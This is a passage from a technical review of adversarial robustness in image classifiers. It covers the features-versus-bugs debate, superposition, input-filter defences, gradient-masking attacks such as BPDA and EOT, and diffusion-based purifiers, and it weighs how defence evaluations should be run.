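where t grows with the attacker's budget. If t is 0.1, the variance of A in the example rises from 1 to about 1.19, while that of B rises from 0.0025 to about 0.117. B's weight relative to A's then falls from 40 to about 1. A filter that cut B to roughly a fortieth would have the same effect on the balance between the two features.

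In this simple case, filtering and adversarial training involve the same trade-off between clean and attacked accuracy. But adversarial training can find B by attacking the network, while a filter's designer has to know in advance where B is.

Robustness does not always require giving up accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues also describe data on which a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, but ordinary training produces one that is accurate and not robust. On such data, a filter that removed the input direction unnecessary for accurate classification could make the classifier robust without reducing its accuracy.

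The example also lets the filter weaken B separately from A, which no image filter can do. JPEG, blurring and the Wiener filter act on pixels or frequencies, and robust and non-robust features can share both, so weakening B in a photograph usually weakens part of A too. Deep networks also combine features in non-linear ways and often make mistakes on filtered images because the images look unfamiliar, whereas the toy classifier loses only the information in B. These two differences make filters look more effective in the example than they are in practice. A third difference has the opposite effect, because everything the attacker can exploit in the example is useful, while a real network may also have weaknesses that don't improve its accuracy.

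### Perturbations without useful features

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built perturbations that exploit weaknesses of this kind. The method modifies PGD so that each step pushes the attacked network towards the wrong class while keeping ten other networks, trained from different random starting weights, on the right one. At an L-infinity budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, these perturbations fooled the attacked network on 98.6% of images but a newly trained network on only 0.8%. Ordinary PGD perturbations fooled the attacked network on 99.6% of images and the new one on 52.1%.

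Nakkiran then repeated the experiment with fixed wrong labels. A network trained on ordinary PGD examples reached 23.7% accuracy on normal test images, while one trained on the new perturbations reached 2.5%. The second network agreed with the shifted labels on 75.9% of test images, so it had learned to give the visible objects their wrong labels. Its training images contained no hidden evidence about the true classes that it could use instead.

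Nakkiran also constructed a problem in which the data have no fragile features. Each image is all black or all white, with slight noise around pixel values of −1 or +1, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier can withstand changes of 0.9 per pixel. But when Nakkiran trained a ResNet18 until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 per pixel changed its prediction on almost every test image. Stopping the training early gave a robust network. A filter that rounds each pixel to −1 or +1 would erase all such perturbations without removing anything a classifier needs.

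Ilyas and colleagues had not denied that such faults exist. They replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) that useful features account for at least part of the vulnerability and that fixing a network's faults would not remove that part.

The mix of faults and features that a normal attack exploits therefore affects what a filter can achieve. Crawford and colleagues estimated this mix by running each attacked image through four other networks with the same architecture but different starting weights. They count a perturbation as a "bug", or a fault of the attacked network, if the other networks hardly react to it. Their score runs from about 0, for no reaction, to about 1, for a reaction as large as the one to a real change of class. The table shows the share of successful PGD examples on CIFAR-10 that scored below 0.1.

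| Budget | Examples scoring below 0.1 (%) |
|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3 |
| 3/255 | 39.6 |
| 5/255 | 14.5 |
| 8/255 | 0.2 |

At the usual budget of 8/255, then, almost every successful PGD example also affects other networks. The trend may help explain why JPEG and similar filters recovered much more accuracy from the smallest perturbations than from larger ones. The smallest ones may exploit faults in a way that almost any change to the image undoes.

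Crawford and colleagues also found evidence of this when they applied random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes to attacked images. The network had been trained on the same kinds of change. It still gave the attacker's label 95.1% of the time for ordinary PGD examples with a budget of 16/255, but returned to the true label 85.7% of the time for examples built with Nakkiran's method. These figures cannot replace a test of JPEG or a Wiener filter, because crops and rotations are not smoothing filters and 16/255 is a large budget. They suggest, however, that a filter's success against one kind of perturbation is a poor guide to its success against the other.

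### Are the features really useful?

Some critics questioned whether the mislabelled images taught the new networks non-robust features at all. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that small perturbations might also contain faint traces of robust features, and tested this by training a linear model on only ten features from a robust linear classifier. With random wrong labels, the model reached 23.5% on the normal CIFAR-10 test set, so part of the 63.3% in the original experiment probably came from robust features. With fixed wrong labels, it reached 6.8%, which is below chance. The original 43.7% result with fixed wrong labels is therefore better evidence for useful non-robust features, as Goh also concluded.

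Another objection, from Wallace (2019) in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, is that the new network may simply learn to copy the one that produced the perturbations, a process called distillation. Ilyas and colleagues answered that the result also holds when the two networks have different architectures, so the new one cannot be copying weights. If it copies features, those features must be useful, because it does well on normal images. Nakkiran's perturbations support this answer. The attacked network agreed with their labels too, but they taught the new network nothing about the true classes.

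Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether the features help with anything besides ordinary classification. They trained networks on "robust" and "non-robust" versions of CIFAR-10 using four methods. One method used labels. The other three learned without them, by matching altered copies of an image, filling in hidden patches or removing noise. They then trained a simple classifier on what each network had learned and divided its accuracy by the accuracy from normal images. In the worst of the four methods, robust features kept 0.791 of the normal accuracy and non-robust ones only 0.307.

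Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning. This is a reasonable objection to calling them real properties of frogs or trucks, but it does little to help a filter designer. The network behind the filter is usually a classifier trained with labels, and these shortcuts help it classify images correctly, so removing them still lowers its accuracy on clean images.

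Filtering may greatly reduce accuracy on medical images, where fine texture can matter. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the argument to medical image collections and describes the features as noise-like patterns that people generally cannot interpret.

### The superposition account

A more recent explanation is that adversarial examples exploit superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions in its activation space. The overlap does little harm on normal images, which activate only a few features at a time, but an attacker can activate many at once. If 50 unrelated features each overlap with "pedestrian" by 0.1, raising all 50 by 0.1 raises the network's reading for "pedestrian" by 0.5.

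Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition makes networks vulnerable to adversarial examples, using small networks that represent 100 features with 20 units. More superposition generally made the networks easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet, they could vary only the robustness and had to estimate superposition indirectly. They accept that other causes may contribute. They also suggest that networks can learn from mislabelled adversarial images because the perturbations contain mixtures of features that are useful elsewhere.

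Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used the overlaps between features in small networks to calculate the best perturbation in advance. PGD found perturbations in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. They consider superposition sufficient but not necessary for adversarial examples, and see it as an addition to the explanation that perturbations are made of useful features.

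Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, linked the two explanations more directly. Adversarial training made small networks with 30 strong and 70 weak features drop exactly the 70 weak ones, which Elimadi had labelled non-robust. This is unsurprising given the set-up, because the strong features were 30 times as large and the attack's budget was a tenth of the average size of the whole input, enough to swamp any weak feature.

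If superposition is the main cause, a perturbation consists of faint traces of many patterns, each of which matters in some other image. A suitable filter would suppress a pattern where it is faint and keep it where it is strong. JPEG does something like this when it rounds small coefficients to zero. A Wiener filter with fixed gains weakens all patterns at the same frequency by the same factor, so it doesn't treat faint patterns differently from strong ones.

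### Features or artefacts of the architecture?

The grid that Kapoor and colleagues found in perturbations against ICNet is harder to explain as useful features. It changed when they changed the network's interpolation method, although the street scenes stayed the same. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, proposes treating such patterns as artefacts, a category between signal and noise. An artefact comes from the way a system processes its input, but it can still contain information. A lens flare, for example, is produced by the lens but reveals where the light source is. Buckner also cites the checkerboard patterns in pictures made by early generative networks. Engineers traced these patterns to the spacing used in the layers that enlarge the image, and then learned to reduce them.

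Evidence from image classifiers suggests that architecture is seldom the whole explanation. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on perturbations computed for a ResNet-50. Those that learned most from the perturbations were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples, as expected if different architectures pick up similar features. Li and colleagues found that adversarial examples transferred well between three architectures trained with labels but poorly between training methods, even when the architecture was the same. The comparison networks used by Crawford and colleagues shared the attacked network's architecture, so their measure cannot distinguish a useful feature from a weakness common to every ResNet-50, and would count both as useful features.

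A perturbation can also attack a useful feature and have a form that comes from the architecture. Suppose the network in the earlier eight-pixel example, which reads only the first and fifth pixels, uses them to judge overall brightness, a useful feature. An attacker who follows the gradient adds 8 to those two pixels only. This two-pixel pattern comes from the architecture, and a filter that keeps only frequency 0 removes it by spreading the change evenly, which leaves a change of 2 at each pixel. The filter doesn't alter an evenly lit clean image. But the attacker could have added 8 to all eight pixels within the same L-infinity limit, and that change would pass through the filter intact, so the useful feature is still open to attack.

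If the features account is right, a filter strong enough to stop the attack will also lower clean accuracy, even if engineers retrain the network on filtered images. If artefacts do the damage, a filter should be able to remove them with little loss of clean accuracy wherever clean images have little content at the same frequencies. The Wiener results on ICNet don't show which prediction is right. The combined filter lowered clean mIoU by 0.5 points and recovered about a fifth of the mIoU lost under attack. Either removing an artefact or weakening a useful feature could produce this result. In the two-feature example, halving the useful feature B lowers clean performance by 0.4 points and recovers about 13% of the loss under attack.

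A better experiment would split each ICNet perturbation into the part at the grid frequencies and the rest, then add each part separately to clean images at equal strength. If the grid part did little damage, it would be a by-product, and removing it would give little protection. If it did fool ICNet, the researchers could test it on two more sets of networks, one with the same training images but a different interpolation method, and the other with the same interpolation method but different training images. An interpolation artefact should fool only the networks that use the same interpolation method, whereas a feature of street scenes should still work when the method changes.

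Researchers could also repeat the mislabelling test with only the grid part of the perturbation. They would label each pixel with the class ICNet predicts for it in the perturbed image, train a network that uses a different interpolation method on those labels, and test it on normal scenes. If the new network performed well, the grid would contain useful features, and removing it should reduce accuracy. If the network learned nothing useful and the grid's effect depended on the interpolation method, a filter could remove the grid with little loss of accuracy, but replacing the interpolation method might make that filter unnecessary.

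## What happens when the attacker knows about the filter?

Most of the filter results so far come from attacks computed on the network alone. An attacker who knows about the filter can run PGD on the whole system, f(g(x)), but this often fails at the first attempt too. The filter may have removed the perturbations, or it may only have masked the gradient, in which case a better attack will still succeed.

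### Why a rounding filter stops PGD

The earlier filter that rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 32 turns 99, 100 and 101 all into 96. A small change in the input makes no difference to the output, so the slope of g is zero. The only exceptions are the rounding boundaries, where the output jumps and has no slope at all. By the chain rule, the gradient that PGD needs is a product:

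$$\nabla_x L(f(g(x)), y) = g'(x)\,\nabla_z L(f(z), y), \qquad z = g(x)$$

The first factor is zero almost everywhere, so the product is zero however sensitive the network is. PGD then has no gradient to follow and stays at its starting point, so the defence appears highly robust in the test.

In a toy example, a network computes the score 3a − b − 200 from two pixel values and labels the image "pedestrian" when the score is positive. The clean image has a = 115 and b = 109, and the attacker may change each value by up to 8. Without a filter, the score is 36 and the worst perturbation lowers it to 4, so no allowed change alters the label. With the filter, the network receives 128 and 96, and the score is 88. PGD makes no progress because the gradient is zero. But an attacker who lowers a to 111 and raises b to 113 changes the filtered values to 96 and 128, and the score falls to −40. The filter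 has made this image easier to attack, although PGD's failure makes it look harder.

### Replacing the filter on the backward pass

BPDA runs the real filter forwards but uses a smooth stand-in for it when computing gradients. The simplest stand-in is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged and has a slope of 1. The approximation is then

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_z f(z)\Big|_{z=g(\hat{x})}$$

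The attacker filters the current image, computes the network's gradient at the filtered image and applies that gradient to the unfiltered one. In the toy example, the gradient is 3 for a and −1 for b, so the attack lowers a and raises b, each by 2 per step. The first step gives 113 and 111, which still round to 128 and 96, so the score does not change. The approximate gradient is still nonzero, however, so the second step reaches 111 and 113.

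The identity works as a stand-in for the rounding filter because the filter's graph is a staircase along the line g(x) = x. Each stair is flat, so a slope of 1 is wrong at almost every point, but it is accurate over longer distances because the output rises about as much as the input. The same reasoning applies to any filter whose output stays close to its input, as designers usually intend.

JPEG compression is the standard textbook example. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) gives code in which the forward step compresses the image and the backward step passes the incoming gradient along unchanged.

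Athalye and colleagues found that the attack was many times less effective, or failed completely, when the stand-in replaced the real filter in the forward pass as well as the backward pass. BPDA tends to need more steps than an attack with exact gradients, because its gradients are approximate.

### Averaging over a random filter

A random filter gives the attacker a different gradient on every run, and a perturbation tuned to one random draw may fail on the next. EOT targets the average output over all draws t of the filter. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the attacker can estimate it from k draws:

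$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_x f(t_i(x))$$

Suppose the average gradient at a pixel is 1, and single draws are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 10. One draw has the right sign 54% of the time, the average of 10 draws 62% and the average of 100 draws 84%. If the filter also rounds or compresses, the attacker combines EOT with BPDA.

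Xie and colleagues defended an Inception-v3 network by randomly resizing and padding its inputs. They said that attacking a large number of the possible patterns was computationally impossible. Their own strongest attack used a small, fixed set of patterns and left the network with 32.8% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues instead sampled patterns at every step of their attack, and accuracy fell to 0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the system ten times out of ten.

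### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues use the term obfuscated gradients for gradient masking that results from a defence's design, and they distinguish three causes. Rounding and similar operations shatter the gradient, random filters make it vary from run to run, and passing the image through a network many times can make it vanish or explode. If each of 50 passes halves the gradient, about 10⁻¹⁵ of it is left.

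"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from the 2018 ICLR machine learning conference. Their developers had argued, without mathematical proof, that these defences withstood white-box attacks. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients, and the paper's new attacks defeated six of those seven completely and one partly.

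| Defence | Images | Budget | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 0.031 | 0 |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (a detector) | CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 0.031 | 5 |
| Input transformations of Guo and colleagues | ImageNet | L2, 0.005 | 0 |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 0.031 | 0 |
| Random resizing of Xie and colleagues | ImageNet | L-infinity, 0.031 | 0 |
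| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 0.031 | 9 |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | L2, 0.005 | 55 |
| Adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 0.031 | 47 |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 0.015 | 15 |

The last two rows show the defences that did not obfuscate gradients. PixelDefend and Defense-GAN rebuild the image with a generative model. The L-infinity budget of 0.031 is the usual 8/255. The L2 budgets are root-mean-square changes per value on a scale of 0 to 1.

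The rows are not directly comparable. MNIST consists of handwritten digits, which are much easier to defend than photographs, so the 55% for Defense-GAN does not show that it is better than adversarial training. On ImageNet, Athalye and colleagues used 1,000 images and the harder kind of attack, in which the attacker must make the network output a class chosen in advance.

The paper's text gives the perturbation budget for Guo and colleagues' filters as 0.05, but its summary table gives 0.005, so one of them must be wrong. The text also gives the perturbation as 0.01 on Guo and colleagues' own scale, which is relative to the norm of the image, and this fits the smaller figure, a typical change of about 1.3 levels out of 255. Even this small change defeated the strongest of the five filters. EOT defeated cropping and rescaling, BPDA with the identity function defeated JPEG and bit-depth reduction,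 and the two attacks combined defeated total variation minimisation and quilting.

### Signs that a test has gone wrong

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest an attack has failed for the wrong reason:

- A single-step attack does better than an iterative one. The iterative attack can take the same step and then improve on it, so it has probably got stuck.
- An attack without access to the system's gradients does better than a white-box attack, although the white-box attacker knows more.
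- An attack with an unlimited budget does not succeed every time. Such an attacker could replace the picture altogether.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none.
- A much larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

Thermometer encoding showed the second sign. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 on a ten-level scale becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Its developers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy against their white-box attack, but perturbations made on a different network reduced accuracy to 67%. BPDA reduced it to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves without the encoding. The network had trained against an attack that the encoding weakened, so it had not learned to resist a strong one.

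### Stacking filters

One response is to combine filters that fail in different ways. *Adversarial Example Defenses* tested this idea in 2017 on feature squeezing, which compares the network's predictions before and after filtering. To get past the rounding filter, the attack optimised the perturbation on the network without the rounding step, rounded each intermediate image and checked whether the result fooled the network. For the combined detector, the attack also required the predictions to agree closely enough for the image to pass as clean.

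The attacks succeeded on every image in the settings below. The table shows the average L2 size of the perturbations, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

| Filter | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Rounding (1 bit for MNIST, 3 bits for CIFAR-10) | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Median, 2 by 2 | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Both, as a detector | 4.76 | 0.601 |

Rounding forced the attacker to use larger perturbations, but on CIFAR-10 they were still only about 4 levels out of 255 per colour value. The median filter made almost no difference there. On MNIST, a 5 by 5 median filter made the attack easier, with an average perturbation size of 0.612.

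The figure of 0.945 for rounding alone on CIFAR-10 overstates the protection that rounding gives. It makes the combined detector appear weaker than rounding alone, yet an adversarial image normally has to fool the network after rounding as well to pass the detector. The attack on rounding alone must therefore have missed smaller perturbations that would have succeeded.

The same study combined three independently designed detectors, which raised the perturbation needed for a successful attack on CIFAR-10 only from 0.11 to 0.18. Images that fooled one detector also fooled another in 18 to 96% of cases, depending on the pair, so the detectors' failures were far from independent.

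### Filters that move away from the image

Qiu and colleagues looked for filters that violate BPDA's assumption by changing the image considerably while leaving the network's answer the same. They also wanted the filters to be random and have no usable gradient. Their two designs combine a form of compression with either random resizing or a random distortion that drops and displaces pixels. They reported that targeted attacks succeeded less than 7% of the time, even after 10,000 rounds of combined BPDA and EOT.

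The result is weaker than it sounds because Qiu and colleagues describe BPDA as replacing the filter with the identity function, an approximation that their design makes inaccurate. An attacker can use a different approximation. For example, if a filter shifts part of the image by three pixels, a good approximation shifts the corresponding part of the gradient back by three pixels.

### Many random transforms

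*Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense* (Raff, Sylvester and colleagues, 2019) presents BaRT, a defence that relies on variety. It applies a random selection of image transforms in random order, each with random settings. Choosing five out of 25 transforms gives about 6.4 million sequences. Raff and colleagues reported up to 24 times the accuracy of earlier work under attack, even after allowing for obfuscated gradients. NVIDIA, whose processors ran the experiments, put accuracy under attack at 57.1%, counting an answer as correct if the true class was among the network's top five.

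Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, rebuilt BaRT and attacked it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with a budget of 16/255. The original evaluation had used BPDA with small neural networks trained to imitate the transforms. Sitawarin and colleagues compared this approach with other ways of getting a gradient. Clean accuracy was about 88%. The table shows accuracy under attack in per cent.

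| Gradient of the transforms | All transforms | Only those with a gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Learned stand-ins | 52.3 | 65.3 |
| Identity | 36.5 | 41.3 |
| Exact where possible, learned stand-ins otherwise | 25.2 | 26.1 |

BaRT seemed robust partly because the attack on it used a badly chosen approximation of its transforms. The learned approximations worked less well than treating each transform as the identity. Each of their output pixels depends only on input pixels fewer than 11 pixels away, so they cannot reproduce a crop that moves content all the way across a 224-pixel image. They were also trained on untransformed images, whereas in the attack each one receives the output of the previous transform, and errors add up along the chain.

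Sitawarin and colleagues then tried to build the best defence of this type, using only transforms with exact gradients and tuning the settings automatically for robustness. Their own attack reduced its accuracy on Imagenette from 89.0% to 6.3%. Ordinary EOT reduced it only to 70.8%, so testing with EOT alone would have made the defence look successful. An adversarially trained network kept 37.1% at the same budget, although its clean accuracy was lower, at 78.3%.

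The improved attack differs from EOT mainly in how it handles noise. It averages the network's raw class scores over the random draws before computing the loss, which is the highest wrong-class score minus the correct-class score. It gives more weight to gradients that flow through the network's shortcut connections, which vary less between draws. It also combines several running averages of past gradients. The running averages alone reduced accuracy only to 23%, and the other two changes alone reduced it to 51%.

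AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, left accuracy at 85.5%. It usually stops attacking an image once the network misclassifies it, which makes sense for a fixed system, but with a random filter the network may classify the same image correctly on the next draw.

The 2023 textbook by Mucsányi and colleagues nevertheless lists BaRT among the best defences available, a year after the new attack.

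### The limits of randomness

Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022), found that attackers can break most random filters without EOT. Earlier attacks on the filters of Guo and colleagues and of Xie and colleagues had used 30 draws at each of 1,000 steps, or 30,000 gradient computations. With one draw per step, plain PGD succeeded on 99% of images against the Guo filter after 1,000 steps and on all images against the Xie filter after 200.

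An attack that takes many small steps averages out the filter's randomness even without EOT. In the earlier example, a single draw gave the right sign 54% of the time, so after 1,000 steps the pixel has taken, on average, about 80 more steps in the right direction than in the wrong one. At 0.1 levels per step, that moves it 8 levels, which is the full budget. EOT helped only when the filter was very random. Against strong Gaussian noise, a targeted attack succeeded on 40.3% of images with EOT and 34.8% without, using 1,000 gradient computations in each case.

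More randomness creates another difficulty, because the network still has to classify the transformed images correctly. Engineers usually train it on these images, and it learns to ignore the transforms. In the extreme case, it gives the same answer with or without the filter, so the filter provides no protection. Gao and colleagues observed this with up to six BaRT transforms on Imagenette. Training on transformed images raised clean accuracy above 90%, while the attack's success rate rose to nearly 100%.

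They also prove the trade-off for a simple case with one input value. The value is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the classifier uses its sign to predict the class. The defence adds a random number with a mean of 1, which shifts the input and makes it noisier. The table shows the results of their formulas for noise with a standard deviation of 1 and an attacker who can move the input by 0.5.

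| Classifier | Clean accuracy (%) | Correct answers that survive the attack (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1 | 82.2 | 69.1 |
| Random shift | 71.1 | 85.7 | 60.9 |
| Random shift, boundary adjusted | 76.0 | 83.9 | 63.8 |
| The same, with a vote over many draws | 84.1 | 82.2 | 69.1 |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the middle column, where the random shift helps until training and voting restore clean accuracy. The last column shows that the defended classifier gets fewer attacked inputs right than the undefended one. It looks more robust in the middle column only because that measure leaves out the inputs that the defence itself causes it to get wrong.

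Random filters can still hinder an attacker who has few queries and does not know the transforms, since the noise disrupts the search for an adversarial example. Gao and colleagues warn that such an attacker may be able to work out the transforms and then average over them offline.

### The same filters tested both ways in 2026

*ARB4WM*, the June 2026 benchmark on simulated control tasks, measured how much a filter's benefit depends on the attacker's ignorance. It attacks agents that learn an internal model of their surroundings from camera images and use it to choose actions. The defence tests covered eight tasks and used both single-step and ten-step attacks. The benchmark scores a filter by the share of lost performance that it restores:

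$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{filtered} - \text{attacked}}{\text{clean} - \text{attacked}}$$

Recovery is the share of the score lost to an attack that the filter restores. If an agent scores 900 on clean images, 300 under attack and 600 under attack with a filter, recovery is 0.5. The researchers first measured recovery against attacks on the agent alone, then against attacks that used BPDA and EOT to account for the filter. They call the difference between the two recovery values the adaptive gap.

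JPEG compression and median filtering recovered the most against unaware attackers, but they also had larger adaptive gaps than added Gaussian noise. The researchers attribute these larger gaps to the filters' regular structure, which an attacker can model. Noise recovered little even against unaware attackers and sometimes made performance worse, so its small gap does not show that it is a better defence. Ranking the filters only by their results against unaware attackers would have favoured those that relied most on the attacker not knowing about them.

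### What a credible test includes

A claim that a filter makes a model robust should specify the images tested, the norm and budget of the perturbation, and what the attacker knows. Athalye and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that the attacker can't see the defence's random draws, but not that the attacker has limited computing time, since a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second.

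The attack must target the filter and model together, using exact gradients where they exist and several different approximations where they do not. It should run until further steps and random draws no longer lower accuracy. Sitawarin and colleagues' attack needed more than 1,000 steps to reach that point. Gao and colleagues advise tuning ordinary PGD first, since it may only need a smaller step size. Evaluators can check the gradients by using query-only attacks, by testing perturbations made on another network, or by raising the perturbation budget until accuracy reaches zero.

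Researchers should also combine the results of different attacks image by image, counting the system as correct on an image only if every attack fails. If two attacks each fool the system on a different half of the images, accuracy is 50% under either attack alone but 0% against an attacker who can try both.

A test of a random filter has to define what counts as a successful attack. *Stochastic Security* (2020), which proposes a random defence of its own, argues that both attacker and defender should use the average output over many draws, because an average over only a few may be different. This suits a system that votes over many draws. If an attacked image fools the network on 20% of draws, such a vote is almost always right, but a system that acts on a single draw is wrong 20% of the time. A test should also show that the randomness improves the defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial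 Example Defenses* (2020) concludes that defences rarely benefit from randomness unless they use it in a principled way.

If the designers change the filter after the test, they need to test it again with an attack designed for the new version. Publishing the code and the trained network lets others attack the filter too. Sitawarin and colleagues had to rebuild BaRT because its developers could not release their own version.

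Finally, a fair test needs to compare the defence with adversarial training as well as with an undefended network. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, adversarial training kept 45.3% accuracy under the strongest attack, compared with 29.9% for the tuned random-transform defence and 0% for an undefended network. The two defences had almost the same clean accuracy.

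## Do learned purifiers do better than fixed filters?

A fixed filter applies the same rule whatever the image shows. A purifier learns from many clean images what such images look like, and it rebuilds each incoming image to resemble them. In the earlier example with two features, the attack reversed the fragile feature B, and a filter could restore B only by judging from feature A what the image showed. Unlike a fixed filter, a purifier can try to make that judgement, and it might succeed.

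### Autoencoders, GANs and pixel models

A denoising autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short code and expands the code into an image again. Its designers damage clean images with noise or an attack, n, and train the network to return the originals:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\,\|g_\theta(x+n)-x\|_2^2$$

The code has little room for patterns that clean images rarely contain, so the network tends to drop them. If several clean images could have produced the same damaged one, their average gives the smallest squared error, but it looks blurred.

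Defense-GAN uses a generator G, a network that turns a short list of numbers z into an image. For each incoming image, the defence searches for the z whose picture G(z) is closest to it, and gives G(z) to the classifier instead. None of the attacker's pixels reach the classifier, but the defence replaces any image that G cannot produce with a different one.

PixelDefend uses a model that predicts each pixel value from the values before it. It replaces each value in turn with the most probable one within a set distance of the original. If that distance is 16, a value of 108 can become anything from 92 to 124. Adaptive attacks in 2018 broke PixelDefend and partly broke Defense-GAN.

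### Adding noise and taking it away

A diffusion model learns to remove noise, and most recent purifiers use one. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, describe a discrete and a continuous version. In the discrete version, each forward step shrinks the image slightly and adds a little Gaussian (normally distributed) noise of variance β. Many steps combine into a single jump:

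$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\varepsilon, \qquad \bar\alpha_t = \prod_{s=1}^{t}(1-\beta_s)$$

Here ε is random noise. A network ε_θ learns to predict that noise from the noisy image. The reverse process subtracts part of the prediction at each step and adds a little fresh noise z:

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{x_t - c_t\,\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{1-\beta_t}} + \sigma_t z, \qquad c_t = \frac{\beta_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}$$

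A purifier starts this reverse process from the incoming image, where an image generator would start from pure noise. DiffPure, which Weili Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses the possibly attacked image x + r as x₀, adds noise to reach a chosen step t*, runs the denoiser back to step 0 and classifies the result. Training the diffusion model requires no adversarial examples.

DiffPure itself uses the continuous version, in which the steps become infinitely small. The forward and reverse processes are then

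$$dx = \mu(x,t)\,dt + \sigma(t)\,dw, \qquad dx = \big[\mu(x,t) - \sigma(t)^2\,\nabla_x \log p_t(x)\big]dt + \sigma(t)\,d\bar w$$

where μ describes the shrinking, σ the strength of the noise, and w and w̄ are random walks. The gradient of log p_t, called the score, points towards more probable noisy images. A network estimates it.

### How much noise?

The noise has to mask the perturbation but leave the object recognisable. The DiffPure paper proves that clean and attacked images become harder to tell apart as the noise grows, a theorem restated in *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026). The theorem doesn't guarantee that the purified image still belongs to the original class. With too much noise, the reverse process can produce a realistic image of a different class, such as a frog instead of a dog.

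The two-feature example, in which B is more accurate than A but easier to reverse, can show this trade-off in numbers. Suppose a purifier adds noise to both features, uses the noisy values to work out which class is more probable, and returns a typical image of that class.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Clean accuracy (%) | Attacked accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7 | 7.6 |
| 0.1 | 91.0 | 49.8 |
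| 0.2 | 86.3 | 68.7 |
| 0.5 | 82.0 | 74.4 |
| 1 | 76.2 | 70.8 |
| 2 | 67.4 | 63.7 |

A little noise hides B, whose two class means are only 0.2 apart, but hiding A takes much more. Above about 0.5, the noise damages A too, and accuracy falls on both clean and attacked images. Deleting B did better, with 84.1% accuracy on clean images and 78.8% on attacked ones, but the designer has to know where B is. Adding noise doesn't require that knowledge, as long as the fragile features are small.

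Photographs show a similar loss. When Nguyen and colleagues reconstructed a photograph of a panda with the type of model that DiffPure uses, the bamboo stick disappeared at a noise level of 4, and the panda's shape was no longer recognisable at 16.

### The falling scores of DiffPure

Most tests of diffusion purifiers use CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The table lists successive results for the continuous version of DiffPure, all with the same type of classifier.

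| Attack | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|
| BPDA, treating the purifier as the identity | 86.1 |
| Approximate gradients, as first reported in 2022 | 70.64 |
| Gradients from a purifier with fewer, longer steps | 50.6 |
| DiffAttack, as its developers reported | 46.88 |
| Exact gradients | 42.75 |

The discrete version kept 35.29% accuracy under exact gradients, compared with the 54.69% that DiffAttack reported. Clean accuracy was about 93% for both versions.

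Du and colleagues quote the 70.64% and 46.88% from the earlier papers without giving the number of images. Their own tests used 510 images, so their results are uncertain by about 4 percentage points either way. The drop from 46.88% to 42.75% could therefore be chance, but the drop from 70.64% is far too large for that.

#### Why the gradients matter

The purifier runs its denoising network 100 times in these tests. Computing the exact gradient normally requires storing the intermediate results of every run, which soon fills a graphics processor's memory. The DiffPure evaluation therefore used the adjoint method, which solves a second equation to estimate the gradient. Small errors at each step can leave the final estimate pointing in a poor direction.

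Du and colleagues store only the image and the random noise after each denoising step. They then work backwards, recomputing one step at a time and applying the chain rule:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_t} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{t-1}}\,\frac{\partial x_{t-1}}{\partial x_t}$$

This gives the exact gradient in about twice the time, and the memory it needs on the graphics processor no longer grows with the number of steps. When they ran the adjoint attack themselves, DiffPure kept 91.7% accuracy, so that attack had barely worked. (They give the sample as 100 images, but the percentages fit 60.)

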